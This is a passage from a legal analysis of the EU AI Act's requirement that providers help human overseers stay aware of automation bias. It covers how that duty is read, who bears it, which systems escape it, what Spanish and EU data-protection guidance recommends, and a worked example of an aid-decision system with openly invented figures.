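| What the provider supplies | Notice reading | Design reading | Effectiveness reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph about automation bias in the instructions | Complies | Falls short | Complies only if recruiters who have read it can catch enough wrong rankings |
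| The same paragraph and a banner that recruiters click away unread | Complies | Complies if the banner's presence is enough | Falls short if recruiters still miss too many wrong rankings |
| A screen that hides the ranking until the recruiter has assessed the applicant, with no mention of bias | Falls short | Arguable | Complies with paragraph 1 if recruiters catch enough wrong rankings, but point (b) remains doubtful |

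As the last row shows, a provider with a well-designed interface but no written warning might not meet the literal wording of point (b). A warning takes almost no effort to add, so it is still worth including.

### Would a checklist be enough?

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) take a less demanding approach in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper by researchers in psychology, information security and machine ethics. They expect compliance testing to fall between checklists and experiments. Their sample checklist includes an item on whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, which puts the notice reading into an audit question.

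They doubt that such items would achieve the Act's goal of reducing risk. Their alternative is to have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect and correct its errors. But this requires people trained in empirical methods, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear whether a provider would have to repeat the study after each software update or change of staff. This uncertainty would affect small firms without a compliance department most, and some might give up on using AI systems.

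Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running experiments where a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would work badly for automation bias. It is nearly always clear whether recruiters were told about the bias, so the checklist would rarely lead to an experiment, however often the recruiters followed wrong rankings. It would be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how risky the use is, or on signs in the system's records that overseers almost never disagree with it.

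They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that a company constructs afterwards. The requirement to set test thresholds in advance offers some protection, because the company must commit to a definition of success before it sees the results.

### Design before information

A provider could win the argument for the notice reading and still be in breach of the Act, because Article 9 has its own rules on how to deal with risks. Under Article 9(5), the risks that remain after the provider has taken its measures must be acceptable. In choosing those measures, the provider must ensure three things:

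1. It eliminates or reduces the risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, it adopts mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It provides the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, trains deployers.

A written warning about automation bias falls under the last of the three measures in Article 9(5). The article does not expressly rank them, but its wording implies an order. Control measures are for risks that design cannot eliminate, so the provider has to consider design first. The provider must supply information in every case, so information supplements the other measures rather than replacing them. If the maker of the ranking software could reduce over-reliance by changing the interface, it cannot rely on the manual alone.

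Automation bias can lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights even if, as a provider might argue, it is not itself such a risk. For example, a radiologist may miss a cancer because the software marked nothing. Article 9 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that such misuse can be unintentional. If a manual tells recruiters to check every ranking, failing to check becomes misuse. The provider can hardly call this misuse unforeseeable, since it warned against it and the Act names the tendency. The warning therefore makes it harder to argue that nothing else was necessary.

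The provider has a better argument under Article 9(3), which limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design "or the provision of adequate technical information". The "or" might suggest that information can be enough, but paragraph 3 only identifies the risks that the provider must address. The choice of measures falls under paragraph 5, and information would be the main measure only for a risk that design could not reduce.

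How far the provider must go is less certain. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible", and the final Act replaced this with "in as far as technically feasible". Some scholars conclude that the change lets a provider weigh the cost of a measure against its benefit. The new phrase is weak support for that conclusion, because a measure can be technically feasible and very expensive. Article 9(4) supports it better, because it refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. Either way, a provider that has considered no design changes has not weighed their costs against their benefits. Article 9(5) also does not require every change that engineers could make. For example, it gives no reason to build a new interface that would not reduce the risk of over-reliance.

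### The same order in product safety

Makers of medical devices have worked with this order for years. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, they consider safe design first, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and last information for safety and, where appropriate, training. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets out much the same steps in an "order of priority". The maker of the mammography software must already follow that order.

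An annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 compared the standard with the EU directives then in force and concluded that manufacturers should not count information given to users as reducing risk any further. The 2019 edition dropped this position. Information can now count as a risk control measure, but the manufacturer must verify separately that each measure is in place and that it works. A manufacturer can easily show that a warning about automation bias is in the manual, but showing that the warning works requires evidence of its effect on readers.

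The AI Act lacks the words "order of priority". Lawmakers seem unlikely to have left them out on purpose, because the three steps otherwise follow the medical-device rules so closely, though a provider could argue that they did. The European standards bodies have also kept the idea. Their draft standard, prEN 18228, sent out for comment in May 2026, has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control" with a separate part on how to apply it. The next clause covers implementing and verifying control measures, and the introduction includes monitoring whether the controls are effective throughout the system's life. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971 and describes its general approach as based on established product-safety principles.

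CEN-CENELEC's draft defines the "state of the art" as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research if it is still experimental. This is less demanding than the state-of-research benchmark that Laux and Ruschemeier propose for harmonised standards. The draft's definition would help providers, who could probably ignore a promising interface that only a few laboratory studies support. But warnings could also remain the accepted practice for as long as most of the industry uses nothing else.

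The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. It refers to a companion draft, prEN 18229-1, for human oversight requirements. Both texts can still change.

### What is proportionate?

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow different measures for different systems. Suppose a small company sells software that advises caseworkers on 200 disability-benefit claims a year, and a larger one sells applicant-ranking software that its customers use for 100,000 applications a year. Both systems are wrong in 10% of cases, and overseers accept half of the wrong outputs. Each company could spend €200,000 on a new interface that would cut the share they accept to 30%.

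Over five years, the new interface would prevent 20 errors in the benefits tool and 10,000 in the ranking software. Each error prevented would cost €10,000 in the benefits tool and €20 in the ranking software. The maker of the ranking software would find it very hard to argue that the redesign is disproportionate. The maker of the benefits tool has a stronger argument, but it isn't conclusive, because a disabled person who wrongly loses a benefit could easily lose more than €10,000 over several years.

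The calculation changes for measures that take time instead of money. If the overseer spent two minutes writing down her own view of each case before seeing the system's advice, this would add less than seven hours a year to the work on disability claims. For a recruiter who handles 500 applications a day, it would add almost 17 hours a day. Proportionality therefore affects the kind of measure as well as the amount of effort. The benefits tool can rely on slow checks of every file, which are cheap to set up. The ranking software needs a quicker check or one that covers only some applications, and its maker can afford to develop it.

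Small numbers are a weaker excuse than the cost per error suggests. The criteria in Article 14(3) do not include the number of users or the provider's budget. The Act defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and neither is lower for a claimant because few other people apply. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this tension to the Act's foundations in both product-safety law and fundamental-rights law. Product-safety law measures harm against a baseline of acceptable risk, so totals and averages matter, while fundamental-rights law uses proportionality to give each person the greatest possible protection. Citing the €10,000 figure is a product-safety argument, and a claimant could reply that her rights do not depend on the size of the provider's market.

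Whether a warning is enough also depends on who is expected to oversee the system. Article 9(5) requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. Trained caseworkers with an hour for each file may need only a well-placed reminder and a form for recording their own assessment. A shop owner who uses the ranking software twice a year has no such training, so the provider cannot assume that she will understand a technical explanation of automation bias.

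A short written warning may be proportionate for a safety component that shuts down a machine by itself, because there is little human reliance on its output that an interface could correct.

### What has the Commission published?

Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the awareness duty. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice about the work of the Commission's AI Office, lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among those planned for 2026.

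The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission says that guidelines on the requirements will follow. The law firm Arthur Cox concludes from the drafts that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider therefore cannot treat the presence of a recruiter as a reason to do less about automation bias.

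Guidelines on Article 14 could still endorse any of the three readings, and authorities would probably follow them in most cases. But the European Commission notes in the May draft that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court is unlikely to rule on the awareness duty before the duty starts to apply in December 2027, so the first providers will have to choose a reading themselves.

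## Who bears the duty, and which systems escape it?

The awareness duty binds only the provider, but the overseers it concerns work for the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this focus on the provider to the EU's approach to product safety, which centres on whoever supplies the product. They report that lawmakers discussed shifting a significant part of human oversight to the users of AI systems, but the adopted Article 14 does not reflect this. The provider therefore has to guard against a bias that depends partly on how other organisations run their workplaces.

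### Who controls the causes of automation bias?

The table lists the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier collect, plus time pressure. They say the deployer controls how work is organised. The finer division between providers and deployers follows from what each decides in practice.

| Cause | What the provider controls | What the deployer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Layout, default settings, order of the screens | Only the settings that the provider offers |
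| Information shown | What the system displays about each case | Which other records the overseer can consult |
| Workload | Nothing directly, but it can recommend a limit | Number of cases per overseer |
| Time pressure | Any timers or queues in the software | Deadlines and targets |
| Task complexity | Number of steps the software demands | Difficulty of the cases, and any other tasks done alongside |
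| Accountability | Whether the software records who decided and why | Whether anyone reviews the decisions |
| Training | Content of the material it supplies | Time for training, attendance, refreshers |
| Fatigue | Almost nothing | Shifts and breaks |
| Personal traits, such as conscientiousness | Nothing | Choice of overseers |
| Social environment | Nothing | Whether managers accept disagreement with the system |

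Skitka's students had a second task while they watched the gauges. In a workplace, the deployer decides whether an overseer has a second task. Deployers also have some remedies that providers lack. Laux and Ruschemeier mention making teams more diverse and testing people's susceptibility to bias before selecting them, although these strategies target bias in general and may do little about automation bias.

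The deployer controls more of the causes, but not necessarily most of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier do not rank the causes, and they assume findings from other settings also hold for people who oversee AI. If recruiters follow the ranking software mainly because of how it presents its results, the Act is right to put the duty on the provider. But if they follow it because they have one minute per application, even a very good interface may not help much.

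### How the provider's measures reach the workplace

Article 14(3)(b), in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the provider some influence over conditions it does not control, because the provider can specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe these measures. Article 26, in the same edition, then requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to those instructions.

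Suppose the maker of the ranking software finds in tests that recruiters stop opening the applications after handling about 150 in a day. It could specify a daily limit of 150 per recruiter, and an employer who ignored the limit would risk breaching Article 26(1). Article 26(3) protects the employer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities "for the purpose of implementing the human ...", so the employer seems free to choose how to keep to the limit, but not to ignore it. It could hire a second recruiter or spread the work over more days. An instruction to "allow enough time for each application" would leave the employer far more room.

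This arrangement depends on the provider being willing to specify demanding measures. A limit of 150 applications a day makes the software more expensive to use, and a competitor that sets no limit will look cheaper. The Act also gives the provider no power to inspect a customer's workplace. The provider can put the limit in the sales contract, but otherwise it is up to the authorities to enforce it.

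Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider of what they find. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. An employer who keeps to the daily limit but sees recruiters accept every ranking may therefore need to report this. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under financial-services law meet the monitoring requirement by following those rules, even if the rules do not address over-reliance.

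### Do deployers have an awareness duty of their own?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers also have a duty concerning automation bias, although the Act doesn't state one. Article 26(2) doesn't explain what competence, training, authority and support are "necessary" for an overseer, so they interpret it together with Article 14. They reason that if lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, deployers should also have to enable awareness of it, to the extent that they control its causes. They describe this reading as possible and, in their view, plausible.

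One objection is that lawmakers named automation bias in Article 14, on oversight design, but not in Article 26, on deployers. Deployers can be fined for breaching Article 26, and a fine requires a reasonably clear rule. The 2026 amendments slightly strengthen this objection because they did not add automation bias to Article 26, and they weakened the general AI literacy duty in Article 4, which now requires only measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy.

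In practice, this dispute matters mainly when the provider's instructions omit automation bias. If the instructions for the ranking software call for training on it, the employer must provide that training under Article 26(1), whatever Article 26(2) implies. Even if they don't, a recruiter who has never heard of automation bias hardly has the necessary training for a role in which the Act expects her to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore have the better argument on training.

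Their argument is weaker for workload. As they acknowledge, a lighter workload can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, so an implied awareness duty would not clearly require a lighter workload. The word "support" in Article 26(2) is a better basis for that requirement. An employer who gives a recruiter one minute per application is not giving her the support she needs to oversee the system, even if she is aware of her own biases.

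The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 too. The Commission could use them to clarify for employers whether Article 26(2) requires training on automation bias.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer that rebrands or changes a system can take on the explicit duty itself. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition, treats a deployer as the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants changes its purpose in this way, so the employer has to meet the awareness duty for its own recruiters.

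An employer could also make a substantial modification without realising it. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For example, the ranking software might hide each ranking until the recruiter has assessed the applicant, and the employer's IT department might bypass this step to save time. If the step was part of how the provider complied with Article 14, the employer would probably become the provider. If the provider had offered an off switch for the step and covered its use in the conformity assessment, the employer would remain a deployer, and the provider would have to show that the system complied with the step switched off.

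The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25(2) has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Without this information, the new provider cannot tell overseers where the system tends to be wrong. The amendments also made breaches of the duty to cooperate punishable by fines.

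However, the original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore exclude such uses in its terms and owe the employer no help under Article 25(2). The employer would then bear the awareness duty even though it may not understand the system's errors and can barely change its interface.

Rebranding is more flexible, because Article 25 lets the parties allocate the obligations differently by contract. A hospital that puts its name on mammography software could agree with the manufacturer that the latter will keep handling these obligations. Article 25 does not explain how such a contract fits with the rule that the original provider stops being the provider.

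The provider may be a company that did not develop the AI. If an AI system is a safety component of a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, and the manufacturer sells the two together under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider. It will need the software supplier's help to meet the awareness duty, and Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them on information, technical access and other assistance.

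### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. At least one of four conditions must apply:

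- The system is intended to perform a narrow procedural task.
- It is intended to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It is intended to detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It is intended to perform a task that is only preparatory to an assessment.

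The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission confirms that if a system is exempt, the high-risk obligations apply to neither providers nor deployers. The awareness duty therefore does not apply, and neither does any similar duty under Article 26(2).

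Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. The problem is clearest in the condition on detecting patterns. A system that flags a teacher's marks as inconsistent with her earlier ones, for example, can be exempt because a person is supposed to review each flag properly before changing a mark. But a reviewer with automation bias may simply accept the flag, and the exemption removes the provider's duty to help the reviewer stay aware of that tendency.

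The European Commission's draft, which appeared after Laux and Ruschemeier's article, would narrow this gap considerably if the Commission adopts it unchanged. It requires a narrow interpretation of all four conditions. A system that gives data a score or ranking, or labels documents as more or less useful for the assessment, does more than a narrow procedural task. One that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case is not merely preparatory. A provider also could not escape the duty by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the modules together. The applicant-ranking software fails these tests, and would normally be ineligible for the exemption anyway because it profiles applicants.

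Exempt systems are less likely to cause over-reliance, but they still can. One of the Commission's examples is a system that converts scanned visa files into text and marks duplicate documents. Another gives officials deciding on public benefits general references to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. If the references leave out an exception that would help the claimant, an official who trusts them may never look for it. This would be an omission error, even though the system never evaluated the claim.

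Evidence of over-reliance could, in principle, disqualify a system from the exemption. The Commission interprets the conditions in light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome. If officials almost always follow an output that the provider calls preparatory, there is reason to doubt that it is. But the assessment that the draft describes includes only the system's intended purpose, the reason it would otherwise be high-risk, the condition that applies and the reason it does not involve profiling. It does not require evidence of how people use the output.

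Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the self-assessment should refer explicitly to Article 14(4)(b), so that a provider could claim the exemption only after checking the relevant safeguards. This would be a sensible addition to the final guidelines. For now, oversight happens mainly after release. Under Article 80, authorities can re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply, and they can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

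The 2026 amendments left the four conditions unchanged but made the database less informative. Providers previously had to register a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the member states where the system was available, according to the earlier list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The amended list, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, omits both. A claimant could find out that a provider considers its system preparatory, but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment. Systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a non-public section. According to the copy of the original Act on the legal website Springlex (2024), those entries do not include the condition on which the provider relies.

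### Products and older systems outside the duty

The 2026 amendments matter more for AI in regulated products. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, while for products under Section B they mostly take effect through each sector's own legislation. The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to an AI safety component that shuts down a machine. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk requirements, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

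In civil aviation, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components, but Article 14 does not itself bind the maker of a cockpit system.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or user assistance unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This does not affect the mammography software if it is a medical device in its own right, but another new provision, Article 2(13), could. It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements for products under Section A because the sector's own law offers equivalent or better protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15, including the awareness duty. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce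 the risk of use errors but does not mention automation bias, so the Commission would find it difficult to show that the protection is equivalent.

Systems already on the market may be the largest gap in the early years. Under Article 111(2), a system released before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation's recitals, the release date of the first unit counts, so a provider can keep selling the same model. If the ranking software is on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, private employers could still buy it in 2030 without the awareness duty applying. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

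The delay to the high-risk rules gives providers more time to release products under this exception. The exception also gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning older interfaces in ways that reduce over-reliance, because a redesign might count as a significant change to the design, and they would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

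## What can a provider put into the instructions, the interface and the training?

When the awareness duty applies to a system, the provider can address it through the instructions for use, the interface and the training material. There is still little official advice on what to put in them, and none of it is binding. The most specific advice on Article 14(4)(b) comes from AESIA, the Spanish supervision agency, which recommends training and deliberate errors. Draft standards also cover automation bias, but following them does not yet give a provider legal protection.

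### Spain's two measures

The Spanish guides came out of a regulatory sandbox, a pilot project in which participants worked on the Act's requirements with experts and potential supervisory authorities. The version of 10 December 2025 is meant to help providers until harmonised standards exist, and AESIA planned to revise it once the Digital Omnibus passed.

AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, the English version of its guide to Article 14, treats point (b) mainly as a matter of responsibility. It explains that people can trust an AI system's output even more than another person's, so overseers must know that the final decision is theirs and must be properly trained in the work the system supports. This covers only part of the clause, because a benefits official may know that she is responsible for a decision but not know in which cases the system is likely to mislead her.

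AESIA recommends training on three subjects: the design measures taken to meet each of the Act's requirements, the interfaces for monitoring those measures, and the governance system, including risk management. Automation bias is not listed separately. It would presumably come up under the first subject, but a provider that used the list as a course outline could easily leave it out. AESIA also recommends assessing trainees to check that they have learned the material. For a smart insulin pump, one of its examples, it recommends continuous training and assessment, with special attention to new versions of the data or the model. This fits the word "remain" in the clause, because an update can change the kinds of mistakes a system makes, and overseers may keep looking for the old ones.

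AESIA's other measure is a forced-error mode, which makes the system produce some deliberately wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer switches it on in a test environment with realistic data and cases. Overseers process the cases, and the deployer analyses how they respond to the wrong outputs. AESIA recommends doing this before the system goes live and as a training exercise. In the insulin-pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The last step matters because a doctor could catch the error by rejecting every proposal, without knowing the right dose.

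AESIA is inconsistent about how strongly it recommends this mode. In its notes on point (b), it tells providers to include the mode, but in its detailed description it says only that a system "may" have one. In its list of technical documents, it expects the provider's manuals to describe the mode. It does not specify how many errors the exercise should contain, how obvious they should be, how often the deployer should repeat it or what counts as a pass.

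Both of AESIA's examples use wrong proposals, which lead to commission errors. To test for omission errors, the provider would also need cases where the system fails to give a warning, for example about missing data.

### Should forced errors appear in real work?

AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because a deliberate error in live work could lead to a real one. Airport-style X-ray screening, however, tests screeners while they work, using a technique called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts realistic but fictional threats into the X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they found or missed each one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this technique and recommends similar "awareness checkpoints"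 for automated decision-making, such as simulated anomalies or short questions about a scenario.

Live insertion has a clear advantage over a test environment, because people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so their results could overstate how alert they normally are.

AESIA's concern is justified when the forced error affects a real person, such as a patient who might receive the wrong dose. It is much weaker when the whole case is invented, because the software can withdraw the case before anyone acts on it. Invented cases would work better in a benefits office, where officials do not usually know the applicants, than in a clinic where a doctor knows her patients. They would still take time away from real applicants, and the provider would have to keep them out of payments and statistics. Using them in live work would also depart from AESIA's advice,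 so the provider should document why this is safe.

### More detailed advice from the data protection supervisor

The EDPS paper, published on 23 September 2025, covers automated decision-making in general, including systems without AI. The EDPS states that the paper does not offer a legal interpretation, so it cannot settle what Article 14(4)(b) requires. For a provider writing a training course, it is still more useful than the Spanish guide.

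The EDPS recommends showing overseers a sample of cases in which the system was wrong and teaching them how to respond to the most common failures. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. It also recommends covering:

- how the system works, and what it can and cannot do
- how to approve or reject an output and regain control of the decision
- whether to look especially for false positives or false negatives
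- what makes a decision good when there is no single correct answer

The EDPS warns that even the colours of an interface can lead people to accept a decision hastily. It advises against both showing too much information and oversimplifying. It recommends confidence scores and explanations of the system's results, although it acknowledges that explanations can increase over-reliance. For tasks that are not urgent, it suggests that the deployer could ask overseers for their own decision before they see the system's, which would also help to detect automation bias.

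The EDPS also recommends having a second person check critical decisions. The second person can review the first one's decision or assess the case without seeing it. Either way, if both start from the system's proposal and it is wrong, both may follow it, so at least one of them should assess the case without the proposal.

Some of the EDPS's advice is about things only the deployer controls. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support they received. Advisers could officially override the categories, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An override button would not have solved this, but the provider of a similar system could use its instructions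 to forbid managers from setting targets for agreement with the system.

### What the draft standards contain

The draft European standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and says the public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October. It sells the text and publishes only the contents list for free.

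Clause 5.5 of the draft, "Automation bias and human factors", has one part on awareness of automation bias (5.5.1) and another on testing for it (5.5.2). Together they take up less than a page, since both start on page 21 and so does the next clause. By comparison, the clause on remote biometric identification runs from page 24 to page 26.

The separate heading for testing suggests that the drafters did not think a written warning was enough on its own. The heading does not show whether providers would have to run tests, because the draft, as DIN describes it, contains both requirements and guidance. It also does not show who would take part in a test or what result would be good enough.

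DIN's contents list includes other headings that matter for the awareness duty: overload, measures for deployers to carry out, training material, instructions for use, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. An annex relates the draft standard to the Act's requirements. A provider can already use these headings to look for gaps in its own plans, but not to show compliance.

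Older guidance refers to the wrong part of the standard for human oversight. The standards bodies originally planned to cover oversight in Part 1, together with logging and transparency, but Part 1 now covers only logging, as the title page in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) confirms. AESIA's guide and *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a February article by the German technical association VDE, still refer to the original plan. VDE expected the standard to cover what the instructions for use should contain, including the competence that overseers need.

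There is also an international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It offers all types of organisations guidance on human control and monitoring, and extends an earlier specification on the controllability of AI systems. According to the ISO/IEC project entry, the draft reached the ballot stage on 24 November 2025. The German enquiry closed on 16 February 2026. Even a final version would not by itself be a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

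### An example: aid for poor families

AESIA's other running example, from its *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025), shows how a provider could combine these ideas. A public authority uses a hypothetical AI system to decide on financial aid for families. The system collects data about the family and the aid it has applied for, predicts the family's risk of social exclusion, determines whether it can receive aid and sets a range for the amount. The system is high-risk under Annex III because it assesses eligibility for public benefits.

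AESIA's two guides describe the official's role somewhat differently. In the practical guide, the system's result directly determines access to the aid, and the official only sets an amount within the proposed range. In the oversight guide, the official validates each amount using the family's economic and social information, and the forced-error exercise requires her to correct a wrong range. If the first description were complete, an official could be aware of automation bias but unable to help a family the system had wrongly refused. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers can disregard or reverse an output, so the example below assumes she can change both the eligibility decision and the range.

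According to AESIA's *Transparency guideline*, the system considers the family's income over time, the number and ages of its members, disabilities, dependent relatives, recurring costs and the local economy. The guideline notes that families without an income record could drop out of the process. It also notes that the system was trained mainly on data from traditional families, so the provider must ensure equal treatment for others, such as single-parent families.

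All test results, time limits and amounts of money below are invented. Suppose the provider tested the system on 2,000 closed applications that experienced officials had decided again without seeing the system's proposals. The provider placed each application in one group and found that 140 proposals, or 7%, were wrong.

### The instructions for use

Article 13 requires the instructions to cover risks, oversight measures, the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The provider of the aid system could therefore use the instructions to tell officials where the errors occur and what to do about them.

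| Type of application | Wrong proposals in the test | Check before deciding | What comes from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months missing from the income record | 50 of 200 (25%) | Ask for recent bank statements or proof of unemployment | AESIA identifies the data gap |
| High medical or housing costs | 18 of 120 (15%) | Compare the costs in the application with those the system used | AESIA lists recurring costs as a criterion |
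| Single-parent or other less common family | 8 of 80 (10%) | Compare the proposal with those for families in similar circumstances | AESIA identifies the data gap and recommends such comparisons |
| All other applications | 64 of 1,600 (4%) | Check income, household members and costs | Nothing, this row is illustration |

These figures are more useful than a statement that the system is 93% accurate. The first three groups make up 20% of the applications but contain 76 of the 140 errors (54%). But the instructions must not suggest that the other applications are safe, because an official who checked only the first three groups would miss the remaining 64 errors.

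The instructions should also explain when over-reliance is more likely. The EDPS mentions time pressure, a decline in vigilance when errors are rare, and the feeling that one is not qualified to challenge the system. A short text for officials could read:

> In tests, about 7 in 100 proposals were wrong, rising to 25 in 100 when months were missing from the income record. People tend to stop checking after a long run of correct proposals, and you may too. Before you decide, compare the family's income, members and regular costs with the data that the system used.

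This wording is an example. It describes the bias, explains how it applies to the reader and gives her something to do. The instructions should also mention what the system does well, so that officials do not start rejecting good proposals. For example, they could state that the system applied the age weightings correctly in all 2,000 test cases.

The instructions could set the deployer a limit of 30 applications per official per day, which would take six hours at 12 minutes each. The EDPS recommends sufficient time for review, but the figure of 30 is only an illustration. The instructions could also tell officials to contact the provider when an amount does not match those for similar families, a case AESIA gives as an example.

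### The interface

Suppose a mother of two school-age children lost her job at the end of March and applies for aid in early September. Her income record shows a monthly wage of €1,400 up to March and nothing after that. The system wrongly fills the gap with her old wage and proposes €100–200 a month in aid. The correct range under the authority's rules is €450–550.

| Step | What happens | What comes from guidance |
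|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | The official sees the application, the documents and the income record, but no proposal | The EDPS suggests a decision before the system's output |
| 2. First assessment | She notices the missing months, finds proof of unemployment and enters €450–550 | The same suggestion, with an invented form |
| 3. Proposal | The system shows €100–200 beside her range in the same neutral colour, and labels the income since April as an estimate | The EDPS warns about colours, and the label is illustration |
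| 4. Explanation | The system shows that the range would be €450–550 if the family had had no income since April | AESIA recommends explaining how different data would change the result |
| 5. Decision | She keeps her range and selects "income data wrong" as the reason | AESIA requires the official to validate the amount, and the list of reasons is illustration |
| 6. Record | The system stores her first assessment, its proposal, her final decision and the reason | AESIA recommends recording the proposal and the final decision, and the rest is illustration |

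This order is practical because, as AESIA notes, aid decisions do not have to be immediate. But if the first assessment adds three minutes per application, an official with 30 applications a day will spend an hour and a half on these assessments. The daily limit has to allow for this time, or officials will soon enter a careless range just to reach the proposal.

Storing the first assessment lets the deployer distinguish an official who independently reached the same result as the system from one who dropped a correct assessment to follow it. If the system stored only its proposal and the final decision, the two cases would look identical. When an official changes their assessment, someone still has to check which result was right, because the system may have detected a cost that the official overlooked.

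The form should not make disagreement harder than agreement. If officials had to write an explanation only when they rejected a proposal, they would save time by accepting it. In this example, the official selects one reason from a short list whether she keeps or changes her first assessment. The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. The provider can therefore state in the instructions that managers must not treat a high number of overrides as poor performance in itself.

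Instead of a permanent banner, a reminder could appear in two situations:

- The application belongs to a group with many errors. The reminder names the problem and the check, such as "Income since April is missing. Ask for proof."
- The official has accepted 15 proposals in a row without opening the supporting documents. The reminder tells her this and adds that people often stop checking after a run of correct proposals.

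The second reminder comes closest to the wording of Article 14(4)(b), because it makes the official aware, while she is working, that she may be over-relying on the system. The EDPS's awareness checkpoints support the general idea, but both triggers and the number 15 are only illustrations. The system could also randomly select one in 20 applications without a reminder for a full check, so that officials don't assume those applications are safe.

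### The training

Before using the system, officials could attend a half-day course. The first part would follow the EDPS's list. It would explain how the system arrives at a proposal, show real examples of its errors and teach officials how to change a decision. It would also explain that wrongly refusing a family is the worse error because the family may be unable to pay its rent, so officials should take particular care with refusals and low amounts.

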